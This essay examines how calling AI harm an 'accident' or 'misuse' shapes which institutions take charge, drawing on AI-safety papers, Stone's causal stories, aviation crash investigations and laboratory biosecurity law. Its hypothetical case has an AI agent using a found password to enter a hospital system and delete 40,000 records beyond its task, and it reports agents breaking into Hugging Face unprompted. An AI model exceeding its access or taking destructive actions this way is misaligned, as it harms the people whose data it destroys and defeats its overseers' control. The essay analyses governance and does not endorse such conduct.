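# How calling an AI risk an accident or misuse decides who has authority over it

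## The two frames and the institutions behind them

People tend to describe harm caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system as either an accident or misuse. An *accident* is unintended harm from a system or organisation that failed or behaved unexpectedly. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Each word is a frame, a description of a problem that identifies its cause and so suggests who should deal with it. The choice of frame matters because some of the institutions that might take charge can act only if somebody intended the harm.

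AI researchers settled on the distinction between accident and misuse between 2016 and 2019, mostly to organize their own work. Versions of it now appear in government-backed risk reports, legal scholarship and AI companies' safety plans.

### One hospital, two accounts

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, gets into an American hospital's computers one night and deletes 40,000 patient records. In the morning, the staff find logs of a login with someone else's password, a few hours of searching, and a delete command.

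Suppose a criminal had rented the agent, kept a copy of the records to sell back to the hospital, and ordered the agent to destroy the originals. The hospital calls the police and the FBI. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, may offer help and warn other hospitals. A prosecutor looks for the person behind the account, and the order is the best evidence of intent. The company that built the agent is mainly a witness. It receives a legal demand for the account's records and closes the account.

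In a second version of the case, nobody gave such an order. A billing firm had asked the agent to clear up some mismatched invoices. The agent found the hospital's password in an old file, logged in, and deleted the records that did not match. The logs look the same as before, so the hospital may well call the FBI that morning, since it cannot yet tell what happened. Once the billing firm's instructions come out, there is no criminal to look for, and the main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. The calls then go to the company that built the agent, which is best placed to find out why the model behaved as it did, and which is now investigating its own product rather than acting as a witness. Calls also go to lawyers, because the patients, the hospital, the billing firm and the AI company will all dispute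 who pays.

American rules on reporting breaches of patient data apply whether or not a criminal was behind the breach, so the hospital would probably notify the health regulator either way.

The case is invented but realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, although no person had told them to.

### Where the split came from

Writers on AI developed the accident frame before the misuse frame. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner does harm by pursuing it. Or the designer may know the right objective, but it is impractical to check often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few checks. Or the objective may be fine, but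 the system decides badly because its training data were poor or its model too crude. The paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot, which might disable its own vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper treated privacy, security and fairness as separate subjects, and noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out the misuse frame twenty months later, after a workshop in Oxford that brought AI safety researchers together with specialists in drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses an AI system, or compromises one, to undermine someone else's security, and contrasted these with the unintended harm discussed in the AI safety literature. It also drew on experience from different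 fields. Computer security supplied red teaming, in which friendly attackers probe a system for weaknesses, and the responsible disclosure of flaws. Other dual-use fields, whose results serve both beneficial and harmful ends, supplied the idea of assessing risks before publication.

Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 and 2018 papers, and the split looks more like a division of labour than a quarrel. The distinction quickly reached students. In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a Cambridge lecture of 1 March 2018, Avin (2018) set "Accident Risk (AI Safety)" beside "Malicious Use Risk (AI Security)" and offered the two papers as the reading.

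In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the division between misuse risk and accident risk as a prevailing approach and criticised it in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition and has no single culprit. They argued that the two older categories cover only the last step before the harm. The obvious remedies for misuse therefore concern a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while those for accidents concern an engineer's competence and caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that the choice of experts followed the same division, with people worried about misuse looking to fields such as biotechnology for lessons and people worried about accidents looking to machine learning engineers.

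By 2022 the scheme was familiar enough that Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of the European Union's draft law, listed accident, misuse and structural risks in half a sentence, with a footnote for each citing the papers of 2016, 2018 and 2019. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, took their definition of misuse from Brundage and colleagues and specified that it excludes incompetent use as well as accidents. They also conceded that what counts as a harmful outcome depends on values, so calling something misuse is already a political judgement. Others disliked the whole scheme, including Krueger (2023) in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*.

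### Why misalignment counted as an accident

Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not want, does not fit neatly under either accident or misuse. It resembles misuse in that a misaligned system might plan its way around safeguards, much as a burglar would. Researchers nonetheless usually classed it as an accident, because they sorted risks by whether any person wanted the outcome. Amodei and colleagues treated a badly specified objective in a superintelligent agent as an extreme case of the cleaning robot's problem. Avin put the alignment problem on a slide about long-term accident risk, with the motto "Competence, not malice".

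There was also a tactical reason to speak of accidents. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017) urged the AI safety community to talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents", with the stated aim of improving policy discussion and research norms. *Proposal*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, likened unaligned AI to an accident with heavy machinery. The writer explained that newcomers kept assuming the worry was misuse, and that society handles industrial machinery better than AI because it does not accept good intentions or one expert's brilliant plan as enough when machinery is involved. A reader replied that an alien mind bent on destroying humanity "sounds like war". Since safety inspectors deal with industrial accidents and armies deal with wars, the two were in effect disagreeing about who should have authority over AI.

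The filing has loosened since. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, described a three-way sort by whose wishes the bad outcome met: in misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it, and in an accident it came about through error, against the wishes of those in power. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, remarked that the speakers at one event could not agree how many types of AI risk there were, but that all of them had misuse and misalignment on the list. (Ngo then proposed dropping the distinction.)

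Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for not classing misalignment as an accident. It distinguishes misalignment from mistakes, in which the AI system does not know that its output will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, with "knowingly" read broadly enough to include instinctive bias. The paper separates the two because they require different safeguards. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary, but a system that acts against its developer calls for methods from computer security, so the paper treats the model as an untrusted insider. It adds that its areas of risk overlap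 and do not cover everything.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws a similar line between accidents and misalignment. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, stays close to the older scheme. It divides the field into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, falls under malfunctions, alongside everyday unreliability such as software making up facts.

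The hospital case without an order is an accident under the definition at the start, whatever the agent "knew", because no person intended the loss. This definition separates human intent, which a good deal of law depends on, from the much harder question of what goes on inside a model.

### Safety and security

Safety is protection against unintended failure, and security is protection against deliberate attack. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message. Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short value that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob recalculates the checksum from the message he receives, *m′*. If CRC(*m′*) differs from S, noise has garbled something in transit. The checksum works against such accidental errors but not against an eavesdropper, Eve, who can alter the message, calculate a new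 checksum for it and send both to Bob. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k*, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot forge without the key.

Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives as a safety problem. They say security involves an asset, a vulnerability and an intentional adversary, such as a hacker or a hostile state. The hospital case has all three if a criminal gives the order. Without that order, the records are still an asset and the stray password is still a vulnerability, but there is no human adversary. Shah and colleagues would count the agent itself as the adversary, while Lin and colleagues would call the event a safety failure, at least as far as the AI system is concerned.

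People use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. Bengio and colleagues include harm from malicious misuse under safety, and reserve security for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Under that definition, an "AI safety" body could take either version of the hospital case. Misuse also doesn't require a breach of the AI system's own security. The criminal's agent worked exactly as its user wished, and only the hospital's security failed.

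### Who can act, and on what

*Jurisdiction* is recognised authority to investigate something, set rules for it or punish it. The term normally applies to states, but here it also covers AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, because they hold that role in practice whenever nobody else can examine or withdraw a model. A *trigger* is a fact that must be established before an institution may act, such as intent, harm or a level of capability. Powers differ by country, but the usual pattern in the United States and Europe is roughly as follows.

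| Institution | What triggers its authority | What it can compel | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A product, firm or activity that its statute covers, often without proof of intent | Documents, inspections, corrections, fines, sometimes withdrawal from sale | Rules, guidance, enforcement decisions |
| Security or intelligence agency | A suspected threat to the nation or its vital systems, usually from a hostile person or state | Varies: some can intercept communications under legal authority, others can only advise | Warnings and technical advice; most findings stay secret |
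| Prosecutor | Evidence of a crime, usually including a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*) | Searches, records and testimony, often through a court | Charges and trial evidence; little about cases that go nowhere |
| Civil court | A claim from someone who has suffered harm or expects to | Disclosure of evidence, compensation, orders to act or stop | Judgments and many filings; settlements often stay private |
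| Laboratory | A breach of its terms of use, a failed test, or a capability level in its own policy | Only its own staff, users and models: it can close accounts or withdraw a model | What it chooses, plus whatever the law requires |

Intent matters most to the prosecutor and, less strictly, to the security agency. If nobody ordered the deletion of the hospital's records, the prosecutor probably has no case, but the regulator, the civil court and the laboratory can still proceed. The last column matters as much as the triggers. A trial would put the agent's instructions on the public record, while an internal inquiry at the laboratory might end in a blog post or nothing.

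The institutions also depend on one another. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a company could make its model's text traceable to the user who produced it, in case police obtain a warrant, and that users who appear to misuse a model could lose access. A prosecutor's case may rest on records that a laboratory decided to keep. Laboratories can also act when there has been no crime or victim. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind tests whether a model is capable of causing severe harm and adds protections if it is.

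It is still unclear whether the frame decides who has authority or the other way around. The frame may come first, so that when people call an event an attack, the security agencies take it over because attacks are their responsibility. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give some support to this view in *What Is AI Safety?*, where they argue that the boundaries of a research field affect which researchers are treated as experts and included in political discussions. But a place in those discussions is much less than the power to search a building or fine a company.

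The frame may instead depend on the powers institutions already have. An agency whose authority covers hostile actors has a reason to look for one. A laboratory that holds the logs can publish the first account of their contents, and it has an interest in how that account reads. On this view, the hospital's morning call to the FBI matters more than any definition, because the first institution to respond describes the event in terms that fit its existing powers.

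When an attack is in the headlines and a security agency takes the lead, the frame may have given the agency its authority, or the agency's existing powers may have come first. A single case may not show which. A clearer test is a case where the description of the risk changes but the facts and the statutes don't. If authority then moves, the frame helped decide who held it, and if it doesn't, the existing powers probably came first.

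## How an account of cause gives an institution authority

In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone explained how a description of cause might give somebody power. She started from the difference between a misfortune and a problem. People put up with a bad condition while they blame it on fate or nature, but they begin to ask governments for help once somebody persuades them that human beings caused it or could stop it. Stone called such accounts of cause "causal stories" and argued that officials, companies and campaigners choose among them strategically.

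### Stone's four causes

Stone sorted the stories by asking whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

| | Someone intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided action | *Mechanical cause*: machines, trained animals or brainwashed people that carry out another's will | *Accidental cause*: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |
| Guided action | *Intentional cause*: assault, oppression, a conspiracy that works | *Inadvertent cause*: unforeseen side effects, carelessness, neglect |

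The mechanical cell is the least obvious of the four. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, quotes Stone's later description of it as covering things with "no will of their own" that people have designed, programmed or trained to produce certain results. Officials who apply a rule without using their own judgement belong there too. The chapter also covers mechanical faults, using the example of the false ballistic missile warning that the state of Hawaii sent out in 2018. A person made the original mistake, but officials preferred a causal story about equipment and blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

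The hospital case fits the table easily if a criminal gave the order. The cause is then intentional, and investigators look past the agent, a mechanical link, to the criminal. If nobody gave the order, the case could go in either right-hand cell. The AI company might call the agent a machine that ran amok. The patients' lawyers would look for carelessness, perhaps in the billing firm's instructions, the hospital's stray password or the company's testing. AI researchers call all of this an accident, but the choice between the two cells affects who pays, because the patients can't sue anyone for an event that is treated like an earthquake.

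Stone's table has no cell for a machine with aims of its own. Shah and colleagues believe that a misaligned system can knowingly cause harm. If so, its action is guided and its result is intended, but the only culprit is the system itself, which prosecutors cannot charge.

People also argue over which cell a harm belongs in. Those accused of causing it tend to call it an accident, while their accusers tend to call it intentional. Stone noticed that statistics help the accusers, because a manufacturer that can predict how many customers a product will kill, and sells it anyway, appears to have chosen those deaths, even though it wanted nobody to die. In *Policy Paradox* (2002), Stone described such disputes as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility".

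According to Stone, a successful causal story can threaten or protect the existing social order, and it can oblige someone to stop an activity, pay compensation or face punishment. It can also create alliances among people who discover that the same cause has harmed them. Finally, it can give particular people, whom Stone called "fixers", the standing to fix the problem. These fixers link an account of cause to the authority to act on it.

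*One Health in the public mind*, a study of how people explain diseases that pass from animals to humans, reduces these explanations to a template in which a villain causes the problem, a victim suffers, and a hero must do something about it. Once the villain is chosen, fewer candidates remain for the hero.

An account of cause does not always determine who has authority, though. *Measles, Media and Memory* (Conis and Hoenicke, 2021) applied Stone's categories to 309 articles, chosen from more than 4,000, that covered measles in the *Los Angeles Times* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* over five decades. When the vaccine arrived in 1963, the papers treated measles as an accident of nature. From the late 1960s they blamed inadvertent causes, such as parents who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without foreseeing the effect. After 2000 they increasingly blamed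 people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation.

Stone had associated inadvertent causes with liberals and intentional causes with conservatives, so the coverage was moving in a conservative direction. Vaccination policy moved the other way, as the federal government took a larger role in providing and overseeing vaccines and local authorities gained stronger powers to require them. The two trends are partly compatible, since a legal requirement is a natural response to deliberate refusal. But blaming stubborn parents does not explain the growth of federal provision, and someone inferring the government's role from the newspapers would have got much of it wrong.

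### Seeking a venue, declaring an emergency

Stone's fixers gain authority when a story succeeds. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in "Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems" (1991), focused more on how people seek the authority that suits them. They called an institution with the power to decide an issue a "venue" and the public understanding of the issue its "policy image." People who keep losing in one venue try to move the issue to another that will be more receptive to their image of it.

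Their main example was civilian nuclear power in the United States. In the 1950s, a federal commission and a single congressional committee controlled nuclear policy, and both presented the technology as progress. Critics later took their worries about safety and the environment to courts, state regulators and other committees. Each institution that took up the issue gave the unfavourable image more publicity, which drew in others. The new description therefore helped move the issue to new institutions, which then spread that description further.

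Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a more drastic change, which they called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually one with official standing, declares that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or another thing the audience values, and asks for measures that the normal rules would forbid. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the declaration, and the government can then act with more secrecy and speed and less debate. Buzan and his co-authors generally regarded securitisation as a failure of ordinary politics and preferred to bring issues back under the usual rules.

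Calling something a crime is a milder step, because a criminal investigation gives the police strong powers but remains inside ordinary law, and a court may eventually test the evidence. American aviation law has a formal procedure for treating an event as a crime.

### The aviation handover rule

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and determines their probable cause. Section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives its aircraft investigations priority over those of any other federal agency. Other agencies may take part, but they have no say in the Board's decision about the cause. At a crash site, this priority gives the Board the first right of access to the wreckage, according to its regulations on FindLaw.

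The exception is that the Board must give up its priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, notifies it that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the crash. The Attorney General must consult the Board's chairman before determining this, but the chairman has no veto.

The standard is low, because the evidence has only to "reasonably indicate" that a crime "may have" caused the crash, far less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. A low standard makes sense in the first days after a crash, when wreckage may be sinking and witnesses' memories fading, but it also means the FBI can take the lead in a case that turns out to involve no crime. Carelessness, however serious, does not meet the standard, because the act must be both criminal and intentional.

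If a federal law enforcement agency only suspects an intentional crime and tells the Board, the Board keeps the lead but must work with the agency to preserve the evidence.

After a handover, the Board can still continue its own investigation and must still publish a report. The clause gives the FBI no part in deciding probable cause. In effect, the FBI gains priority in investigating, and Section 1131 has no procedure for returning that priority to the Board if the suspicion proves wrong.

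The rule uses the word "accident" even for an event that an intentional criminal act may have caused. In this part of American law, an accident is a kind of event, such as the destruction of an aircraft, whatever its cause. The Board can therefore begin investigating before anyone knows whether a bomb or a broken wire destroyed the aircraft, and intent affects only who leads the investigation. In the AI debate, however, calling an event an accident already involves a judgment about intent.

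Congress added the handover clause in the National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, 2011). It also told the Board and the FBI to revise their 1977 agreement on investigating accidents. Before then, the Board's priority in aircraft investigations had no such exception. The two best-known disputes over who should lead a crash investigation happened before the change.

### TWA 800

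On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island about twelve minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people aboard. Many witnesses described a streak of light, which suggested a missile, and laboratory tests later found traces of explosives on some of the wreckage. James Kallstrom, who ran the FBI's New York office, put hundreds of agents on the case. The NTSB had only about 400 employees to cover every kind of transport in the country.

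The Board had legal priority throughout, but in practice the FBI controlled much of the evidence. FBI agents interviewed the witnesses, and the Board's investigators waited months for full access to the records. Even after the FBI had closed its criminal inquiry, the Board agreed to the FBI's request to leave eyewitness evidence out of a public hearing in December 1997. A Senate subcommittee examined the FBI's conduct in 1999, and the friction between the two agencies probably helped persuade Congress that it needed a clearer rule.

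The evidence for a crime gradually weakened. The explosive traces may have come from an exercise for bomb-sniffing dogs on the same aircraft some weeks earlier. In November 1997, after sixteen months, the FBI announced that it had found no evidence of a criminal act. In August 2000, the Board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank. It could not be certain what ignited the vapour, but thought a short circuit was the most likely cause.

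If the 2000 clause had existed in 1996, the Attorney General could almost certainly have used it in the first week. An aircraft had blown up in mid-air and witnesses were describing a missile, which would have more than met the clause's "reasonably indicate" standard. The FBI would then have had a legal right to the lead it took in practice. The Board could have continued examining the fuel tank, but it would have had no formal way to regain priority when the case for a bomb or missile weakened.

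The early suspicion also affected policy. Within weeks of the crash, President Clinton set up a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Gore, and that autumn Congress paid for machines to detect explosives in luggage. The political scientist Thomas Birkland argued in 2004 that the debates after TWA 800 and the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 left proposals that lawmakers could adopt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The remedy for the actual cause came much later, in 2008, when the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, required airliners to reduce the flammability of their fuel tanks.

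### EgyptAir 990

EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic south of Nantucket on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people aboard. Because the crash happened in international waters, the right to investigate belonged to Egypt, where the aircraft was registered. Egypt delegated the investigation to the NTSB.

Two weeks later, investigators listened to the cockpit voice recorder. The relief first officer, alone at the controls, had calmly repeated an Arabic phrase meaning "I rely on God" as the dive began. The Board's chairman, Jim Hall, prepared to hand the investigation to the FBI. Egyptian officials protested that the Americans had misread a common religious expression, and asked for their own experts to hear the tape. The Board postponed the handover and never made it.

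This case is close to a natural experiment. Between the plan to hand over the investigation and the decision to wait, the tape and the wreckage stayed the same, but a foreign government disputed what the words on the tape meant. The dispute over description mattered, but so did diplomacy, because the objection came from an ally that had the original right to investigate, and the case does not show how much each contributed.

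Under the later rule, the Attorney General would have made the decision, and the recording would probably have been enough. Section 1131 gives foreign governments no part in it, although Egypt could have put pressure on the Attorney General instead.

In its final report, in 2002, the Board attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs. It said it had not determined why he made them, the question that would have mattered most to a prosecutor. Egypt's aviation authority blamed a mechanical fault.

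### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

That restraint is international policy. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The Board's own rules, in the 1997 text of *Title 49* of the federal regulations, likewise describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and are not conducted to determine people's rights or liabilities.

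One reason is that a mechanic who fitted the wrong part is more likely to admit it to someone who wants to redesign the part than to someone who might send the mechanic to prison. American law supports this candour by keeping the Board's reports out of civil suits for damages, although the factual material behind them can still be used in court. Annex 13 likewise restricts the use of cockpit recordings for purposes other than safety investigation.

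The other reason is prevention. Someone looking for a person to blame can stop after finding the guilty one, but a safety investigator also has to ask why the part could be fitted backwards, why the inspection missed the mistake and how many other aircraft have the same fault. The investigator often finds several causes that are not crimes.

None of this works well against an enemy. A promise of no blame will not make a bomber more candid, and a public report on how the bomb got through would help the next bomber. Under Annex 13's version of the handover, an investigator who comes to suspect unlawful interference, such as sabotage or hijacking, must therefore make sure that the aviation security authorities know.

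A handover can also affect what the public learns. The FBI led the investigation of the hijackings of 11 September 2001. The NTSB gave technical help and announced that it did not plan to publish reports of its own on the four crashes. Ordinarily, a disaster on that scale would have produced thick reports and a public file of evidence. (Much of the story came out through a national commission instead.)

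### Three tests

Aviation suggests three ways to check whether a description of cause really helps to decide who is in charge.

Whether a rule depends on intent is the easiest test to check, because the answer is in the text of a statute or policy. Section 1131 clearly does. Such a rule gives the description legal effect, because priority must move once the right official makes the finding. But a rule may go unused, and agencies can ignore it, as the FBI largely ignored the Board's priority in 1996.

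People usually change their description of a cause when they learn something, so few examples show whether a new description alone can move a case to another institution. The FBI left the TWA investigation after a long search for a bomb or missile had failed, so the new description came with new evidence. EgyptAir is closer to a change in description alone, and there the transfer stopped when people challenged the description.

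Similar harms can go to different bodies depending on how they are described. On 12 November 2001, two months after the hijackings, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in Queens, killing 265 people. Many New Yorkers assumed it was another terrorist attack, but officials saw no sign of one, so the Board led the investigation. It published a full report, which traced the crash to the first officer's excessive use of the rudder. The same handover rule had applied to the hijackings, but a different agency took charge of that investigation.

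The comparison also shows how the test can mislead. The FBI took charge of the September crashes because hijackers had in fact caused them. When a description is accurate, the facts, rather than the framing, may fully explain which institution gets authority. The test is more informative when nobody yet knows the cause, or when two descriptions are both fair, as they often are when a criminal exploits a company's careless security.

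### Other explanations

Even a case that passes all three tests may have another explanation. Campbell (2002) reviewed research on how ideas shape policy and found that studies often do a poor job of identifying the mechanism that connects an idea to an outcome. Campbell suggested, among other things, finding out who promoted the idea and under what institutional conditions they had influence.

The most obvious rival explanation is existing law. If statutes decide who takes a case and the description of the event only follows, it should be possible to predict who takes it from the statutes alone. TWA 800 fits this explanation poorly, because the law gave priority to the Board and the FBI took much of the control anyway. But laws can also shape how people describe an event long before it happens. *The politics behind the implementation of the WTO Paragraph 6 Decision*, a study of Canada's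 scheme for exporting cheap medicines, draws on a theory that institutions affect how people define a problem, who joins the debate and which arguments are influential.

Budgets and expertise explain more of what happened on Long Island, but they don't explain when the FBI left. The FBI had enough agents to interview hundreds of witnesses in days, which the Board did not, and the Board had engineers who understood fuel tanks. If resources decided authority, it would follow the people and equipment, whatever anyone called the event. But when the FBI left in November 1997, it still had plenty of money and staff, and it no longer had a suspected crime.

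Party politics should produce a different pattern, in which authority moves after an election or a change of government while the description stays the same. It can also affect a response directly. Clinton created the Gore commission less than three months before a presidential election, when any incumbent would have wanted to look firm on terrorism.

Lobbying is harder to separate from framing, because lobbyists use frames to persuade. After TWA 800, advisory groups with many industry members judged that filling fuel tanks with inert gas would cost too much, which helps to explain why the 2008 rule took so long. By then everyone involved accepted that the tank had exploded, and the dispute was about cost. When a company or agency instead pays to promote one account of the cause, lobbying explains who promoted it, but the frame may still explain why the promotion worked. Judging how much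 the frame contributed would require finding equally well-funded campaigns that failed because their account of the cause did not fit the powers of the institution they wanted to put in charge.

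## Two systems of oversight for one biology laboratory

American aviation law names one lead investigator and has a clause for replacing it, but a biology laboratory that works with dangerous germs must follow two sets of rules at once. *Biosafety* uses sealed cabinets, filtered air and training to protect people from germs. *Biosecurity* uses locks, inventories and checks on staff to keep germs away from people who might misuse them. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety by unintentional exposure and release, and biosecurity by theft, misuse and intentional release, which is almost the same as the distinction between accident and misuse.

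A locked laboratory door helps prevent both accidents and misuse. A sign on the door naming the germs inside puts the two goals in conflict, because firefighters can use it to protect themselves and thieves can use it to find what they want to steal.

American authority over the two grew up separately, about twenty years apart, and the accident side came first.

### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

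In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait.

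The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda, so participants planned for honest scientists who might make mistakes. Other scientists were the obvious people to supervise them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued its Guidelines in June 1976. In 1977, Congress considered bills to extend the rules to private companies but passed none. The Guidelines are still "a term and condition of award", according to a comparison of current and proposed rules by NIH (2026).

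Local committees do most of the daily work. The grant terms in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* require each organisation doing such research to have a standing institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and checks that the facilities, procedures and staff are adequate. A committee has at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post their committees' minutes online. Institutions must also report serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately.

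A committee can refuse or stop an experiment, but only inside its own institution. NIH can suspend or end a grant. Its terms also cover recombinant DNA projects that somebody else pays for, if they take place at an institution that NIH supports for such work. But NIH cannot use the Guidelines to fine anyone, and a company with no NIH money can ignore them. (Cambridge, Massachusetts, filled part of this gap with its own law in 1977, after a public row over a laboratory at Harvard.)

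NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) describes the current scope of the Guidelines as "technique-based". A laboratory may therefore need its committee's approval to add a gene to a harmless bacterium, even though growing a deadly virus in its natural form falls outside the Guidelines.

### Plague by post

The biosecurity rules began with a mail-order purchase in May 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist ties and some training in microbiology, bought three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection in Maryland. Possessing plague was not a crime, so federal prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over how he had ordered it.

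In April 1996 Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which required the federal health department to list the most dangerous biological agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving a listed agent. A laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to report it if it never sent any elsewhere.

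In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators had no complete record of which laboratories held anthrax or who had access to it.

Congress responded within weeks by making it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose and barring some people, including felons, from having listed agents at all. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent to register.

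CDC and the Department of Agriculture enforce that law through the Federal Select Agent Program. The "select agents" are several dozen germs and toxins, including anthrax, plague, Ebola and ricin. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to them against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Inspectors visit the laboratories, and a laboratory that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its registration. Possessing an agent without registering can lead to up to five years in prison. The law applies with or without public funding, so it covers drug companies as well as universities.

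It is less clear how well the checks would have worked in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory who had worked with anthrax legally for years. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors charged anyone, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins would probably have passed a criminal records check.

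A missing vial could now bring in the FBI quickly. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing, and dozens of agents arrived in Lubbock. Butler signed a statement that he had probably destroyed the vials by accident, then withdrew it. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 other counts, most of them about research money and three about a shipment of plague bacteria to Tanzania. He received two years in prison. The trial did not establish why the inventory was wrong, which a biosafety officer would have wanted to know.

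The Select Agent Program also handled plain accidents. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, while cleaning a chamber used for aerosol experiments. The university did not report the infection. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, uncovered it the next year through public records requests. CDC suspended the university's work with select agents in June 2007, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

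CDC could act even though nobody had stolen anything or attacked anyone, because the programme covers anyone who possesses a listed agent, whatever their motive, and requires registered laboratories to work safely and report infections. Congress passed the law out of fear of terrorists, but it also gave the government its strongest power over laboratory accidents.

The misuse frame seems to have mattered most when the two systems were set up. Congress declined to pass a binding law when the worry was accidents, but passed one within a year of the anthrax letters. The comparison is imperfect because recombinant DNA had harmed nobody by 1977, while the anthrax letters had killed five people by 2002.

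### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH paid for both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could start to do so easily, and which mutations to watch for in the wild.

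Both teams had worked under high containment, with their institutions' approval. When they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the concern arose that a terrorist or a hostile state might use them as instructions. The government passed the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts it had created in 2004. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

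The following month 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year. Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. On 30 March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full by the end of June.

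The board could only advise, and the journals could have ignored its advice. The Dutch government, however, required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and got one. European export controls covered know-how about listed viruses, so the Dutch officials, like the CDC in Texas, did not need to suspect anyone of bad intentions to require one.

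This is a fairly good test of what a new description can change when the facts stay the same. The experiments were the same in December 2011 as they had been a few months earlier, when officials saw them as preparation for a pandemic. Describing them as a possible recipe for a weapon brought in different reviewers but did not give them any power to stop publication.

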